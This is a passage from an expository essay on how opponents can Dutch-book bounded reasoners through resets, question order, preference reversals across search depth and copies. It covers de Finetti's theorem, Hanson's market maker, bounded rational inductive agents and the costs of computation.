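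The margin of 0.1 matches the one in the reset example only by coincidence. The margin against resets depends on how far the reasoner's own price moves as it thinks, while the dealer's margin depends on how many customers know more than he does.

The dealer also changes his prices after each trade. After a customer buys at 0.6, the dealer's probability is 0.6, and the formulas give new prices of about 0.69 and 0.5. Glosten and Milgrom prove that transaction prices form a martingale. They also prove that the dealer's estimate approaches that of the informed customers if purchases and sales both remain reasonably likely. A reasoner that has run out of thinking time can therefore still improve its estimate by learning from its customers' orders.

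We can use the formulas to work out what this costs the reasoner. Suppose the claim is true and one informed opponent keeps buying, with no other customers in between. Each purchase multiplies the reasoner's odds by 1.5, so the opponent pays 0.60, 0.69, 0.77, 0.84 and so on. Its gains are

0.40 + 0.31 + 0.23 + 0.16 + … ≈ 1.47,

however many shares it buys. It can't make money by pushing the price up and then selling, because after buying at 0.6 it can only sell at 0.5. But if it can reset the reasoner after each purchase, it buys every share at 0.6 and gains 0.4 each time without limit. It can also move on to a new claim and start again at 0.6. To stop that, the reasoner would have to notice its losses and raise its estimate of q.

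If the opponent that controls the clock is the only customer, q should be 1. The formulas then give a selling price of 1 and a buying price of 0, so the opponent has nothing to gain from trading. Markets can close even when some customers are uninformed. At p = 0.5 the dealer's margin is q/2. If ordinary customers refuse to pay more than 0.1 above what they think a share is worth, they leave once q is above 0.2, and the dealer can no longer recover his losses from them. Glosten and Milgrom add that a closed market stays closed until the insiders leave or their information reaches the dealer some other way, because there are no trades to learn from. The reasoner can't get the information by thinking for longer, because the opponent has stopped its clock.

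### Preferences that reverse with search depth

Some reasoners rank options instead of pricing claims. Suppose one prefers option A when it searches to depth 4 and option B when it searches to depth 8, and will pay 0.01 to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with B. The opponent stops the search at depth 4 and trades it A for B and 0.01. The opponent then lets the search continue to depth 8 and trades B back for A and another 0.01. The reasoner has B again and 0.02 less money. Philosophers call such a series of swaps a money pump. With resets, the opponent can repeat it as often as it likes, and earns 20 from a thousand repetitions.

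Without resets, the depth can only increase, so the opponent has to wait for the preference to reverse again. The reasoner pays at most one fee at the start, if it holds the option it likes less, and then one fee per reversal. With k reversals and a fee of f, it loses at most

(k + 1) × f.

The example has one reversal, so the limit is 0.02. This limit comes from a simple count rather than a published source, but researchers have measured how often the preferences of chess programs reverse.

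Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes how Vladimir Kramnik lost a game in the 2008 world championship match by capturing a pawn with his knight and missing the reply by his opponent, Viswanathan Anand. The chess program Stockfish rates the capture as bad at first, good at depths 9 to 14, and bad again at depth 15, when it finds Anand's reply. Regan's collaborator Tamal Biswas thinks this long stretch of good evaluations satisfied Kramnik and made him stop looking. An opponent who could stop Stockfish at depth 14 and then let it reach depth 15 could charge it once for choosing the capture and again for taking it back.

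Regan also reports, based on more than a million moves in real games, that players search less deeply when they are short of time. He estimates a player's search depth from how deep a program must search before it detects the player's mistakes. This estimate is lower for moves 26 to 40, when time is often running out, than for moves 9 to 25.

Heinz (1998) measured how often deeper search changes a program's choice. He had his program DarkThought search to 14 plies (a ply is one move by one side) and compared the results with an earlier experiment on the program Crafty. At depths of 11 to 14, one more ply still changed the best move in 16% of searches on average. Only 30 to 50% of the new best moves were moves the program had never preferred before. The rest were returns to an earlier favourite, so a program that paid for every swap would have paid to get back a move it had given up.

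*Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* counts best-move changes in 106 positions. Between depths 2 and 14, these add up to 372 changes for DarkThought and 379 for Crafty, or about 3.5 and 3.6 per position. At 0.01 per change, an opponent without resets would have made less than 0.04 per position. In 98 of DarkThought's changes and 111 of Crafty's, the program returned to the best move it had chosen two depths earlier. With resets, an opponent could make unlimited money from a single position where this happened.

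Part of this instability comes from a difference between odd and even depths. A search that ends with the program's own move leaves out the opponent's reply, so its evaluation tends to be too optimistic. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* (Heinz, 1999) found less of this instability with fewer pieces on the board. If a program can predict that its evaluation will fall at the next depth, its evaluations violate the martingale property, and it should lower the current one now.

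The limit on the opponent's income is useful only if reversals eventually become rare. Heinz saw no clear sign of this by depth 14. If the chance of a change stayed at 16%, a patient opponent could collect a fee about every six plies indefinitely. Steenhuisen (2005) took Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth. The programmer Ed Schröder reported in *The law of diminishing returns* (2002) that this chance was below 2% for his program Rebel from 16 plies onwards. If the chance falls by a constant factor at each ply, the expected number of further changes is finite. For instance, if it is 16% at depth 14 and falls by a tenth with each further ply, the opponent can expect about 1.4 more fees, however long it waits. The rate of decline varies, though. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that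 the benefit of deeper search depends on the value of the position and on the quality of the program's evaluation.

The defences are similar to those for prices. A program can remember its deepest search and ignore shallower ones, or it can always search to the same depth so that its preference never reverses. It can also refuse to swap unless the advantage exceeds a margin. If A is ahead by 0.3 at depth 4 and B is ahead by 0.5 at depth 8, a program with a margin of 0.3 will never give up B for A, so the opponent can collect at most one fee. However, the program will also turn down every real improvement of 0.3 or less.

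The reasoner would give up less by keeping such a margin if it could tell which of its preferences were likely to reverse. Braun found that this is difficult. His program chose the same best move after 600 visits as after 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions, so an opponent who could switch between the two budgets would have a reversal to exploit in more than a quarter of positions. Braun wanted to save computing time by stopping searches that had already settled, and he tried to recognize them by how strongly the visits concentrated on one move. However, more searching helped most in contested positions where the visits were already moderately concentrated, and simple thresholds tended to stop the search in those positions. If the reasoner used the same thresholds to decide when it could safely drop its margin, it would often do so just before its preference reversed.

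## An opponent who chooses the order of questions

Suppose an opponent asks a reasoner whether 1591 is prime. The reasoner has no time to look for factors, so it prices the claim at 0.40. The opponent sells it a share at that price and then asks for the product of 37 and 43. The reasoner multiplies, gets 1591, and lowers its price for "1591 is prime" to 0, so the opponent buys the share back for nothing and keeps 0.40. If the multiplication had come first, the opponent would have gained nothing. The opponent showed the reasoner no proof and allowed the same short time for each question, so its gain came only from the order of the questions.

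### What a question brings to mind

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that people hold information in a form that serves some purposes and not others. Most people know that "dreamt" is an English word and can spell it, but struggle when asked for an English word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an "access table", which lists kinds of question and the information the person can use to answer each.

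*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns this into a theory of betting. Each row of the table now holds a coherent set of probabilities, but the probabilities can differ between rows. When someone attends to a few sentences, the obvious logical connections between them become available in every row and stay available for later questions. In the paper's example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance and might accept. If he first works through its parts one by one, he sees that it must be false and declines. Moriarty should therefore offer the bet before asking about the parts.

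An opponent can use each gap of this kind only once, because the reasoner keeps what it has worked out. Rows with conflicting information are more dangerous. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Suppose she prices "he had a beard" at 0.9 at a line-up and at 0.1 while working on the sketch. A bookie can buy a share from her during the sketch, sell it back at the line-up, and gain 0.80. He can repeat this without resetting her memory, because in Elga and Rayo's model only logical information spreads between rows, so her two opinions don't change.

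Schwarz, writing about his failure to see that a chess move would lead to checkmate, finds this approach more promising than saying that he gave some probability to an impossible position in which the move was safe, though he still calls it "a crude simplification". But for the betting problem, it is enough that the same reasoner gives different prices after different questions.

### Keeping earlier answers

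The witness could protect herself by writing down each answer and making later answers fit the earlier ones. De Finetti proved that this is always possible. He called a price a "prevision", and the result is known as the fundamental theorem of prevision. As Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, state it for probabilities, if a reasoner has coherent prices for finitely many claims, then the price of one more claim is either fixed by the others or can be any number in a closed interval

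[p′, p″].

The lower end, p′, is the price of the most expensive combination of bets on the earlier claims that never pays more than a share in the new claim. The upper end, p″, is the price of the cheapest combination that never pays less than that share.

For example, suppose the reasoner has priced two claims at 0.7 and 0.6, knows of no connection between them, and now has to price "both are true". Owning a share in each claim and owing 1 costs 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. This combination is worth 1 if both claims are true, 0 if only one is, and −1 if neither is, so it is never worth more than a share in "both". A share in "both" is never worth more than a share in the second claim, which costs 0.6. The price of "both" can therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. If the reasoner said 0.2, an opponent could buy "both" for 0.2, sell the reasoner the combination for 0.3, and keep at least 0.1.

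The interval always contains at least one number, so the reasoner always has a safe answer to the next question. If it keeps every answer and chooses each new price from the interval, its prices stay coherent. The converse Dutch book theorem then guarantees that the opponent cannot make a Dutch book against it, whatever the order of the questions. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) gives a version of the theorem that also covers conditional bets.

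The theorem doesn't determine which number to choose, and sometimes the interval runs from 0 to 1. Caprio and Seidenfeld take de Finetti's view to be roughly that you should think hard enough to settle on one number. They contrast this with Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which lets you keep the interval. A reasoner that followed Walley could buy at p′ and sell at p″. Finding the interval can also take a very long time, since it is at least as hard as checking that a list of prices is coherent.

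### Two copies, two orders

A reasoner that follows this rule is safe, but its prices still depend on which question came first. Suppose a slow program will output a whole number N, and consider the claims "N is a perfect square" and "N leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4". They can't both be true, because the square of an even number is divisible by 4, and the square of an odd number 2k + 1 is 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.

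The reasoner knows this. It would price "square" at 0.7 and "remainder 3" at 0.6 if it considered each claim separately. It gives whichever claim comes first its full price, then lowers the other just enough that the two prices add up to at most 1.

| First question | Price of "square" | Price of "remainder 3" |
|---|---|---|
| "square" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "remainder 3" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row is coherent, so an opponent that talks to only one copy of the reasoner can't make a Dutch book. An opponent with access to two copies can ask them the questions in opposite orders. It then buys a share in "square" from the second copy for 0.4 and sells it to the first for 0.7, gaining 0.3 whatever N turns out to be. It can make another 0.3 in the same way on "remainder 3". Since neither copy changes its prices, the opponent can trade as many shares as it likes.

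A record that both copies share would prevent this. If they can't share one, the reasoner can fix the order itself by numbering all claims and, whenever someone asks about one, first pricing every earlier claim. Every copy would then give the same answers. But to answer a question about claim 1,000,000, the reasoner would first have to price 999,999 others, most of which nobody has asked about.

### Asking first and proving later

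De Finetti's theorem assumes that the reasoner knows how its claims are related. Suppose it has never noticed that a perfect square can't leave remainder 3. It offers to buy "square" at 0.7 and "remainder 3" at 0.6, and has no reason to lower either price. An opponent sells it one share of each for a total of 1.30 and only then shows it the proof that the claims can't both be true. At most one share can pay out, so the reasoner loses 0.30 if either claim is true and 1.30 if neither is.

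Learning the proof doesn't help the reasoner recover the money. At any coherent prices it adopts afterwards, the pair is worth at most 1, so it can't sell the shares back for what it paid. If the opponent had shown the proof first, the reasoner would have adjusted its prices and lost nothing.

The trades looked fair to the reasoner when it made them. If two claims have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.3, but the opponent knew that they could not both be true.

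The loss can also grow with the number of questions. If an opponent finds ten mutually exclusive claims that the reasoner prices at 0.6 each, it can sell the reasoner one share in each for a total of 6, and the reasoner gets back at most 1. To be safe, the reasoner would have to pay an average of 0.1 or less per share. With a hundred such claims, the limit would be 0.01, so no fixed margin between buying and selling prices is enough to protect it.

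Requiring only that prices respect obvious connections doesn't solve the problem either. Elga and Rayo point out that a long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to A₁₀₀, then a reasoner that respects every step must price A₁₀₀ at least as high as A₁, even if it is far from obvious that A₁ implies A₁₀₀.

An opponent can exploit this by asking about the two ends first. Suppose the reasoner sees no link between them and prices A₁ at 0.8 and A₁₀₀ at 0.3. The opponent sells it A₁ and buys A₁₀₀, for a certain gain of at least 0.5. If the opponent then asks about A₂, A₃ and the rest in turn, the reasoner has to price each one at 0.8 or more. The price of A₉₉ must be at least 0.8 to fit the price of A₉₈ and at most 0.3 to fit the stored price of A₁₀₀, so no safe price exists. De Finetti's theorem guarantees a safe price for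 each new question when the stored prices are coherent, but these were already incoherent.

A logical inductor would eventually learn to avoid such losses on any sequence of exclusive pairs that an efficient program can generate, but it could lose any amount before then.

### A market maker that charges by a cost function

A reasoner can limit its losses by changing its price as it trades. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, designed an automated market maker that does this. It divides the possibilities into n outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, and keeps a count q_w of the shares it has sold in each outcome w. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, write its cost function as

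C(q) = b log(sum over w of e^(q_w / b)),

where log is the natural logarithm and b is a positive number that the reasoner chooses. A trade that changes the counts from q to q* costs C(q*) − C(q). If this is negative, the trader receives the money. The price of a very small purchase of outcome w is

e^(q_w / b) / (sum over v of e^(q_v / b)).

These prices are always positive and add up to 1. A share in a claim consists of one share in each outcome that makes the claim true, so the prices of all claims are coherent.

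Take the three outcomes "square", "remainder 3" and "neither", with b = 1 and no shares sold yet. Each price is 1/3. One share of "square" costs

log(e + 2) − log 3 ≈ 0.45,

and the purchase raises the price of "square" to about 0.58.

If the opponent sells the share back, it receives exactly the 0.45 it paid. The same is true of any series of trades. Suppose the counts go from q⁰ to q¹, then q², and so on to q^m. The total cost is

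[C(q¹) − C(q⁰)] + [C(q²) − C(q¹)] + … + [C(q^m) − C(q^(m−1))] = C(q^m) − C(q⁰),

because all the intermediate terms cancel. If the opponent ends with the shares it started with, the first and last counts are equal and it has gained nothing. The order of the trades makes no difference to their total cost or to the final prices. A question without a trade changes nothing at all.

The total loss also has a limit. The market starts with all the counts at 0, so C(0) = b log n. Let q be the counts when outcome w turns out to be true. The reasoner has collected C(q) − C(0) and has to pay out q_w. The sum inside C(q) contains the term e^(q_w / b) together with other positive terms, so C(q) is at least b log e^(q_w / b), which equals q_w. Therefore

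loss = q_w − C(q) + C(0) ≤ b log n.

In the example, this limit is log 3, or about 1.10. If an opponent knows that N is a square and buys ten shares, it pays about 8.90 and gains just under 1.10. At a fixed price of 1/3, it would have gained about 6.67, and it could have gained more by buying more shares.

A larger b moves the price less per share, so ordinary customers can trade more at nearly the same price, but it raises the possible loss in proportion. The reasoner can also start from its own probabilities instead of equal prices. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), Hanson describes each trade as replacing the last trader's probabilities with new ones. A trader who raises the probability of the true outcome from r to s gains b log(s/r). The gains of successive traders add up to b log(last/first), where first and last are the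 starting and final probabilities of the true outcome. If that outcome started at probability p, the reasoner can therefore lose at most b log(1/p).

### What this does to the earlier opponents

The opponent with two copies can still make some money if each copy runs its own market, but its own trades soon close the gap between their prices. Suppose the copies start by pricing "square" at 0.7 and 0.4, and b = 1. As the opponent buys from the cheaper copy and sells to the other, their prices meet at about 0.555. The opponent has then bought and sold about 0.63 shares and made 0.095. If the prices were fixed, it would make 0.3 on every share and could trade as many shares as it liked. Hanson proposes that the market makers' owners look for such gaps first and keep the profit themselves.

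The cost function also limits what an opponent can make by asking first and proving later. A reasoner that hasn't noticed that "square" and "remainder 3" exclude each other needs four outcomes, including one in which both are true. If it treats the claims as independent, at 0.7 and 0.6, the probability of "both" is 0.42. An opponent who knows that this outcome is impossible can sell shares in it, but each sale lowers the price of the next one. However many it sells, it receives less than

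b log(1/0.58) ≈ 0.54b.

When the opponent finally shows the proof, the reasoner can delete "both" from the sum in the cost function and continue with three outcomes. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) proves that a market maker can change its cost function in this way after each partial result without raising its worst possible loss. For Hanson's cost function, the reason is simple. Deleting terms can only lower C, so if the new function is C′ and the counts at that moment are q, then C′(q) ≤ C(q). By the time the counts reach q*, the reasoner has collected

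C(q) − C(0) + C′(q*) − C′(q) ≥ C′(q*) − C(0).

The true outcome w is still in the sum, so C′(q*) is at least the payout q*_w, and the loss is again at most b log n.

The limit on the opponent's total gain grows with the number of claims. With m unrelated yes-or-no claims there are 2^m outcomes, so the limit is b log 2^m, or about 0.69b per claim. An opponent that can always ask about something new can therefore keep increasing its total gain. The reasoner could stop this by opening a separate market for each new claim and halving b each time, which keeps the total below 1.39 times the first b. But after ten claims, b is so small that buying one share pushes the price almost to 1, and few customers will want to trade.

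### When the reasoner also changes its mind

So far, only trades and proofs have changed the prices. If the reasoner also moves a price because it has thought for longer, it changes the cost function between trades, so the terms in the long sum no longer cancel.

Suppose thinking raises the starting price of a claim from 0.4 to 0.6. An opponent buys x shares before the thinking and sells them back afterwards. Its profit is

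b log(0.6e^(x/b) + 0.4) − b log(0.4e^(x/b) + 0.6).

With b = 1, one share earns about 0.19. More shares earn more, but never more than b log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41b. The cost function therefore limits the opponent's gain from one change of mind, but not the number of changes. If the opponent can predict the changes, or reset the reasoner and repeat one, its total gain has no limit.

Thinking that only rules out outcomes is safer, because the argument about deleted terms applies to it. The program that computed a digit of pi did this. A market on the ten possible digits can lose at most b log 10, or about 2.3b, however much prices change as a result. This bound fails if a reset brings deleted outcomes back. It also fails for the much more common kind of thinking that makes one outcome look more likely without excluding another.

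To keep a limit in those cases, the reasoner could treat its own thinking as one more customer. Whenever it wanted to change a price, it would have to buy or sell shares in its own market, using a purse that can lose at most B in any outcome. All the customers together, including the purse, can gain at most b log n. If the purse loses B, the others can therefore gain at most

b log n + B.

This resembles the budgets that the logical induction algorithm gives its traders, and it has a similar drawback. A reasoner that has used up its budget on bad guesses can no longer move its prices when it has a good guess.

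### Why exact prices take too long

All these limits assume that the reasoner can compute C(q) exactly. The sum has one term for every combination of truth values, and having to go through them all is also part of why the logical induction algorithm is so slow. Chen and colleagues prove that exact pricing is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

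This holds even if customers can bet only on claims of the form "X or Y", where X and Y are basic claims or their negations. The proof uses the market to count the solutions to a puzzle, which asks for truth values for N basic claims that make k such "or" claims true together. A customer buys b log(2^N) shares in each of the k claims. This multiplies an outcome's term in the sum by 2^N for each of the k claims that is true in that outcome. A solution makes all k true, so its term is 2^(kN), while the term of any other outcome is at most 2^((k−1)N). There are only 2^N outcomes, so if the puzzle has a solution, the terms of all the other outcomes add up to less than 2^(kN). Dividing the sum by 2^(kN) and rounding down therefore gives the number of solutions.

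A small example has two claims, "X or Y" and "not-X or Y". Here N = 2 and k = 2, so each true claim multiplies a term by 4.

| X | Y | Number of the two claims that are true | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | 16 |
| false | true | 2 | 16 |
| true | false | 1 | 4 |
| false | false | 1 | 4 |

The sum is 40, and 40/16 = 2.5, which rounds down to the correct answer of 2. A market maker that could quickly price these trades for hundreds of claims could count solutions just as quickly. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result beyond Hanson's formula to a wider class of market makers.

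Hanson warns that approximate prices could turn a market maker into a money pump. If a customer discovers where the approximation is usually too high or too low, she can bet one way at the approximate price, bet the other way on more basic claims that the market maker prices correctly, and keep the difference. Hanson suggests instead running several small market makers, each covering perhaps a dozen claims that it can price exactly. Their prices may disagree where they overlap, but their total loss to customers can't exceed the sum of their separate limits.

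An approximation can also have its own loss limit. For a race with n horses, Chen and colleagues replace the n! possible finishing orders with an n-by-n table, in which each entry is the price of one horse finishing in one position. After a purchase, the market maker raises the entries the bet covers, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1 within a set tolerance. With ten horses, the market maker tracks 100 numbers instead of about 3.6 million, and Chen and colleagues show that its loss is still bounded. However, the table covers only bets on the positions of single horses, so it can't be used to price a bet that horse A beats horse B.

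## Agents that can decline a bet or pay for more thought

Most of the opponents so far have relied on the reasoner having to trade at its stated prices. A reasoner that is allowed to refuse could turn down every bet and never lose money, but it would also miss guaranteed gains. If somebody offers it "the digit is 5 or higher" and "the digit is 4 or lower" at 0.40 each, refusing both means giving up a guaranteed profit of 0.20. A reasoner that sets a gap between its buying and selling prices refuses only some bets, so it gives up less guaranteed profit.

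The reasoner could instead refuse only those sets of bets that are certain to lose, but these can be hard to recognise. A comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory An Introduction* gives an example with n claims, each of which joins three simple claims or their negations with "and". Suppose the reasoner sells a ticket on each of the n claims for 1, collecting n in total, and each ticket pays n + 1 if its claim is true. The reasoner is certain to lose if at least one claim has to be true, because it then pays out at least n + 1, but it might keep the whole n if all the claims could be false together. To tell which case it faces, it has to work out whether every assignment of truth values makes at least one of the n claims true. This can be slow for the same reason as checking a list of prices for coherence.

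A reasoner that can decline trades can publish any price it likes, so its prices no longer reveal much. Testing its rationality then requires looking at its choices and earnings.

### Choices, estimates and promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces an endless sequence of decision problems. Each problem is a finite list of options, which can include declining a bet. The agent picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In one problem, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi. The agent probably can't compute the digit. If no feasible method predicts such digits better than chance, it should take the 0.6.

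The theory defines rewards only for options the agent takes. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards in advance would always choose the option it had predicted it wouldn't. But an agent that takes the second option always gets 0, and it can learn from that.

Each time the agent chooses an option, it also states how much reward it expects. It has access to a class of hypotheses, usually all those a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis assigns every problem a recommended option and a promised reward.

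The promises prevent unfair comparisons between strategies tested on different problems. Suppose the agent is rewarded with whichever number it picks, and the problems alternate between {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. One strategy always picks the larger number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the larger number if neither is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first strategy only on {0.2, 0.4} and the second only on {0.6, 0.9}, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse strategy looks better. With promises, the agent can compare each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that problem.

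Let e_t be the agent's estimate in round t, r_t its reward, and h_t a hypothesis's promise. The agent must not overestimate on average in the long run. For any margin, however small, there must be a round after which

(1/T) × sum over t ≤ T of (e_t − r_t)

always stays below that margin.

The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where h_t is greater than e_t. It tests the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over its tests so far. The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if the record, as it stands in the rounds of rejection, falls towards minus infinity. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must test a hypothesis infinitely many times if it rejects it infinitely often. It doesn't have to test a hypothesis that it rejects only finitely often.

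Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements, for every hypothesis in the class, a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

### Learning to bet on digits of pi

In round t of their main example, the agent chooses between the binary digit of pi at position 2^t and a sure payment x_t. Suppose x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The rule against overestimating doesn't constrain the agent's choices by itself, because the agent could always take the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which are right on average.

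If we add a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x_t, its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least x_t, and it must earn at least 0.45 on average to avoid overestimating. It can still do this by always taking the sure payment.

Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually stop rejecting this hypothesis too. The agent's estimates are then at least 0.49 when x_t is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when x_t is 0.6, so it has to earn at least 0.545 on average. Always taking the digit earns only 0.5. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the requirement to 0.55, which the agent can reach only by taking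 the digit when x_t is 0.3 and the payment when it is 0.6. It may still make exceptions, but only in a proportion of rounds that shrinks to 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for pseudorandom lotteries. They call an option's payoffs random with means μ_t if no method that runs within a given time limit can choose, in advance, an infinite set of rounds on which the average payoff differs from the average of the means. If a hypothesis in the class can compute the means, and the agent runs within the time limit, the agent's average payoff in the long run is at least the average of the μ_t.

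The limit on the agent's own computing time keeps it from biasing its tests of hypotheses. An agent that could compute the digits could test the hypothesis that promises 0.49 only when it knew the digit was 0, which would give an accurate hypothesis a terrible record.

### What an opponent can still take from a BRIA

Suppose the agent starts each round with 0.50, and an opponent offers it a Dutch book that would leave it with 0.30 whatever happened. A hypothesis that recommends declining and predicts a payoff of 0.50 is always right, so the agent must earn at least 0.50 on average in the long run. It therefore accepts the Dutch book in a shrinking proportion of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any option with a guaranteed payoff that a hypothesis can compute, and they interpret the result to mean that the agent is immune to schemes for extracting money.

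However, the agent can never stop accepting the Dutch book for good. Suppose another hypothesis recommends the Dutch book and promises 1 in every round. The agent can't match that promise in all but finitely many rounds without overestimating, so it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often. It therefore has to test the hypothesis infinitely often, and it loses 0.20 each time it buys the Dutch book. Its average loss per round goes to 0, but its total loss grows without limit. Because the opponent risks nothing, it has exploited the agent by the standard of the logical induction criterion. The BRIA criterion permits these losses as part of testing. An agent would fail that criterion if it kept rejecting a hypothesis that had no such record against it.

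The agent is also myopic, meaning it learns to maximize its reward in the current round regardless of the effect on later ones. An opponent can exploit this by lending it money. Suppose accepting a loan raises the agent's reward from 0.50 to 0.60 in one round, but leaves only 0.20 available in the next. An agent that always declined would average 0.50, and one that always accepts averages 0.40. A BRIA has to learn to accept, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.60 for accepting is right every time. The guarantee doesn't help, since after a loan no option in the next round yields more than 0.20. Logical induction handles bets spread over several days better, because it adds up everything a trader has bought and sold. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a different kind of auction among the hypotheses could optimize across decisions.

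Their own construction uses an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one that has lost its money can eventually afford another test. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

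These allowances can make the agent learn slowly. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the Dutch book and accurately promises 0.30, hypothesis 10 recommends declining and promises 0.50, and no other hypothesis promises anything. Hypothesis 1 always gets back what it bids, so it keeps winning until hypothesis 10 has saved more than 0.30. That takes about 6 trillion rounds, and the agent loses 0.20 in each of them.

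A larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²) cuts the wait to about 250 rounds, but the agent then spends more on bad hypotheses. The total allowance limits how much the agent can overestimate altogether. Over a million rounds, the larger allowance raises this limit from about 24 to about 3,300.

As with logical induction, the definition itself gives no guarantee by any particular time. Neither kind of reasoner can be as fast as every opponent it has to withstand. If a BRIA ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute its choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, and the factor can grow as slowly as its designer likes.

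A BRIA's estimates also don't have to follow the rules of probability. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the kind of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors.

### When thinking costs money

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. An agent that loses utility as it computes needs such an estimate to decide when to stop. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish theories that limit an agent's computation from theories that subtract utility for it. Logical induction and the theory of BRIAs limit computation.

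In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good proposed taking the cost of computation into account. He later used the name "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after allowing for the cost of thinking. Good is also known for the principle that a Bayesian should never turn down free information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual view that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, which the agent has to weigh against the quality of its choice.

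Halpern and Pass (2011) turn this into a formal theory in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. The agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on the program's output and the cost of running it. In their first example, someone is asked whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns 1,000 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and saying "pass" earns 1. If she thinks both answers equally likely, a guess is worth 0 on average, so passing is better than guessing. A calculation certain to give the right answer is worth running only if it costs less than 999 dollars. Like Hacking, Halpern and Pass allow for cases that are logically impossible, such as one in which a composite number is prime.

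They also show that information can be valuable solely because it saves computation. Suppose a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits contains a secret worth a million dollars, and someone has time to try 2^20 combinations. Her chance of opening it is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If she learns the first 20 digits, she is certain to open it. Yet she learns nothing about the secret from those digits, so the ordinary calculation of the value of information would value them at 0.

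Another of their models shows why it can be right to stop early. An agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, which are equally likely at first. It can buy independent signals, each more likely than not to be right. The signals could be runs of a quick but unreliable test of a mathematical claim. Suppose that a correct guess earns 1, each signal costs 0.04, and each is right 70% of the time. The table compares rules for when to stop buying signals.

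| Stop when one answer leads by | Chance of guessing right | Average number of signals | Average reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 0.671 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.593 |

The agent does best to stop when one answer leads by two signals, and it then prices that answer at 0.845. An opponent that has read more signals can profit from this price, and so can one that controls the order of the signals, even if it doesn't know the answer. For example, an opponent with two signals for 1 and two for 0 can show one copy of the agent the 1s first and another the 0s first. Both copies stop after two signals, so the first prices "the bit is 1" at 0.845 and the second prices it at 0.155. The opponent buys the bet from the second copy, sells it to the first, and makes 0.69. Halpern and Pass use a similar model to explain how two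 people with slightly different initial beliefs can hear the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

The calculation in the table assumes that the agent knows how reliable the signals are. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that, in general, estimating what a program will output, or how long it will take, also requires computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* criticises them for still expecting the agent to assign probabilities to unfinished computations, since estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) suggests penalising the agent for calculating these probabilities too, but then it is unclear which decision is best for an agent that hasn't yet calculated them.

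### Opponents the agent will never meet

If the agent in the table never meets anyone who controls its signals, it loses no money on its prices. Philosophers disagree about whether those prices would still be defective. The Dutch book argument is often read as a warning about bad consequences, in which case a reasoner that meets no bookies has little to fear. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, treats incoherence as a fault in the beliefs themselves. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality whether or not anybody bets with her. Christensen suggests the same is true of someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q".

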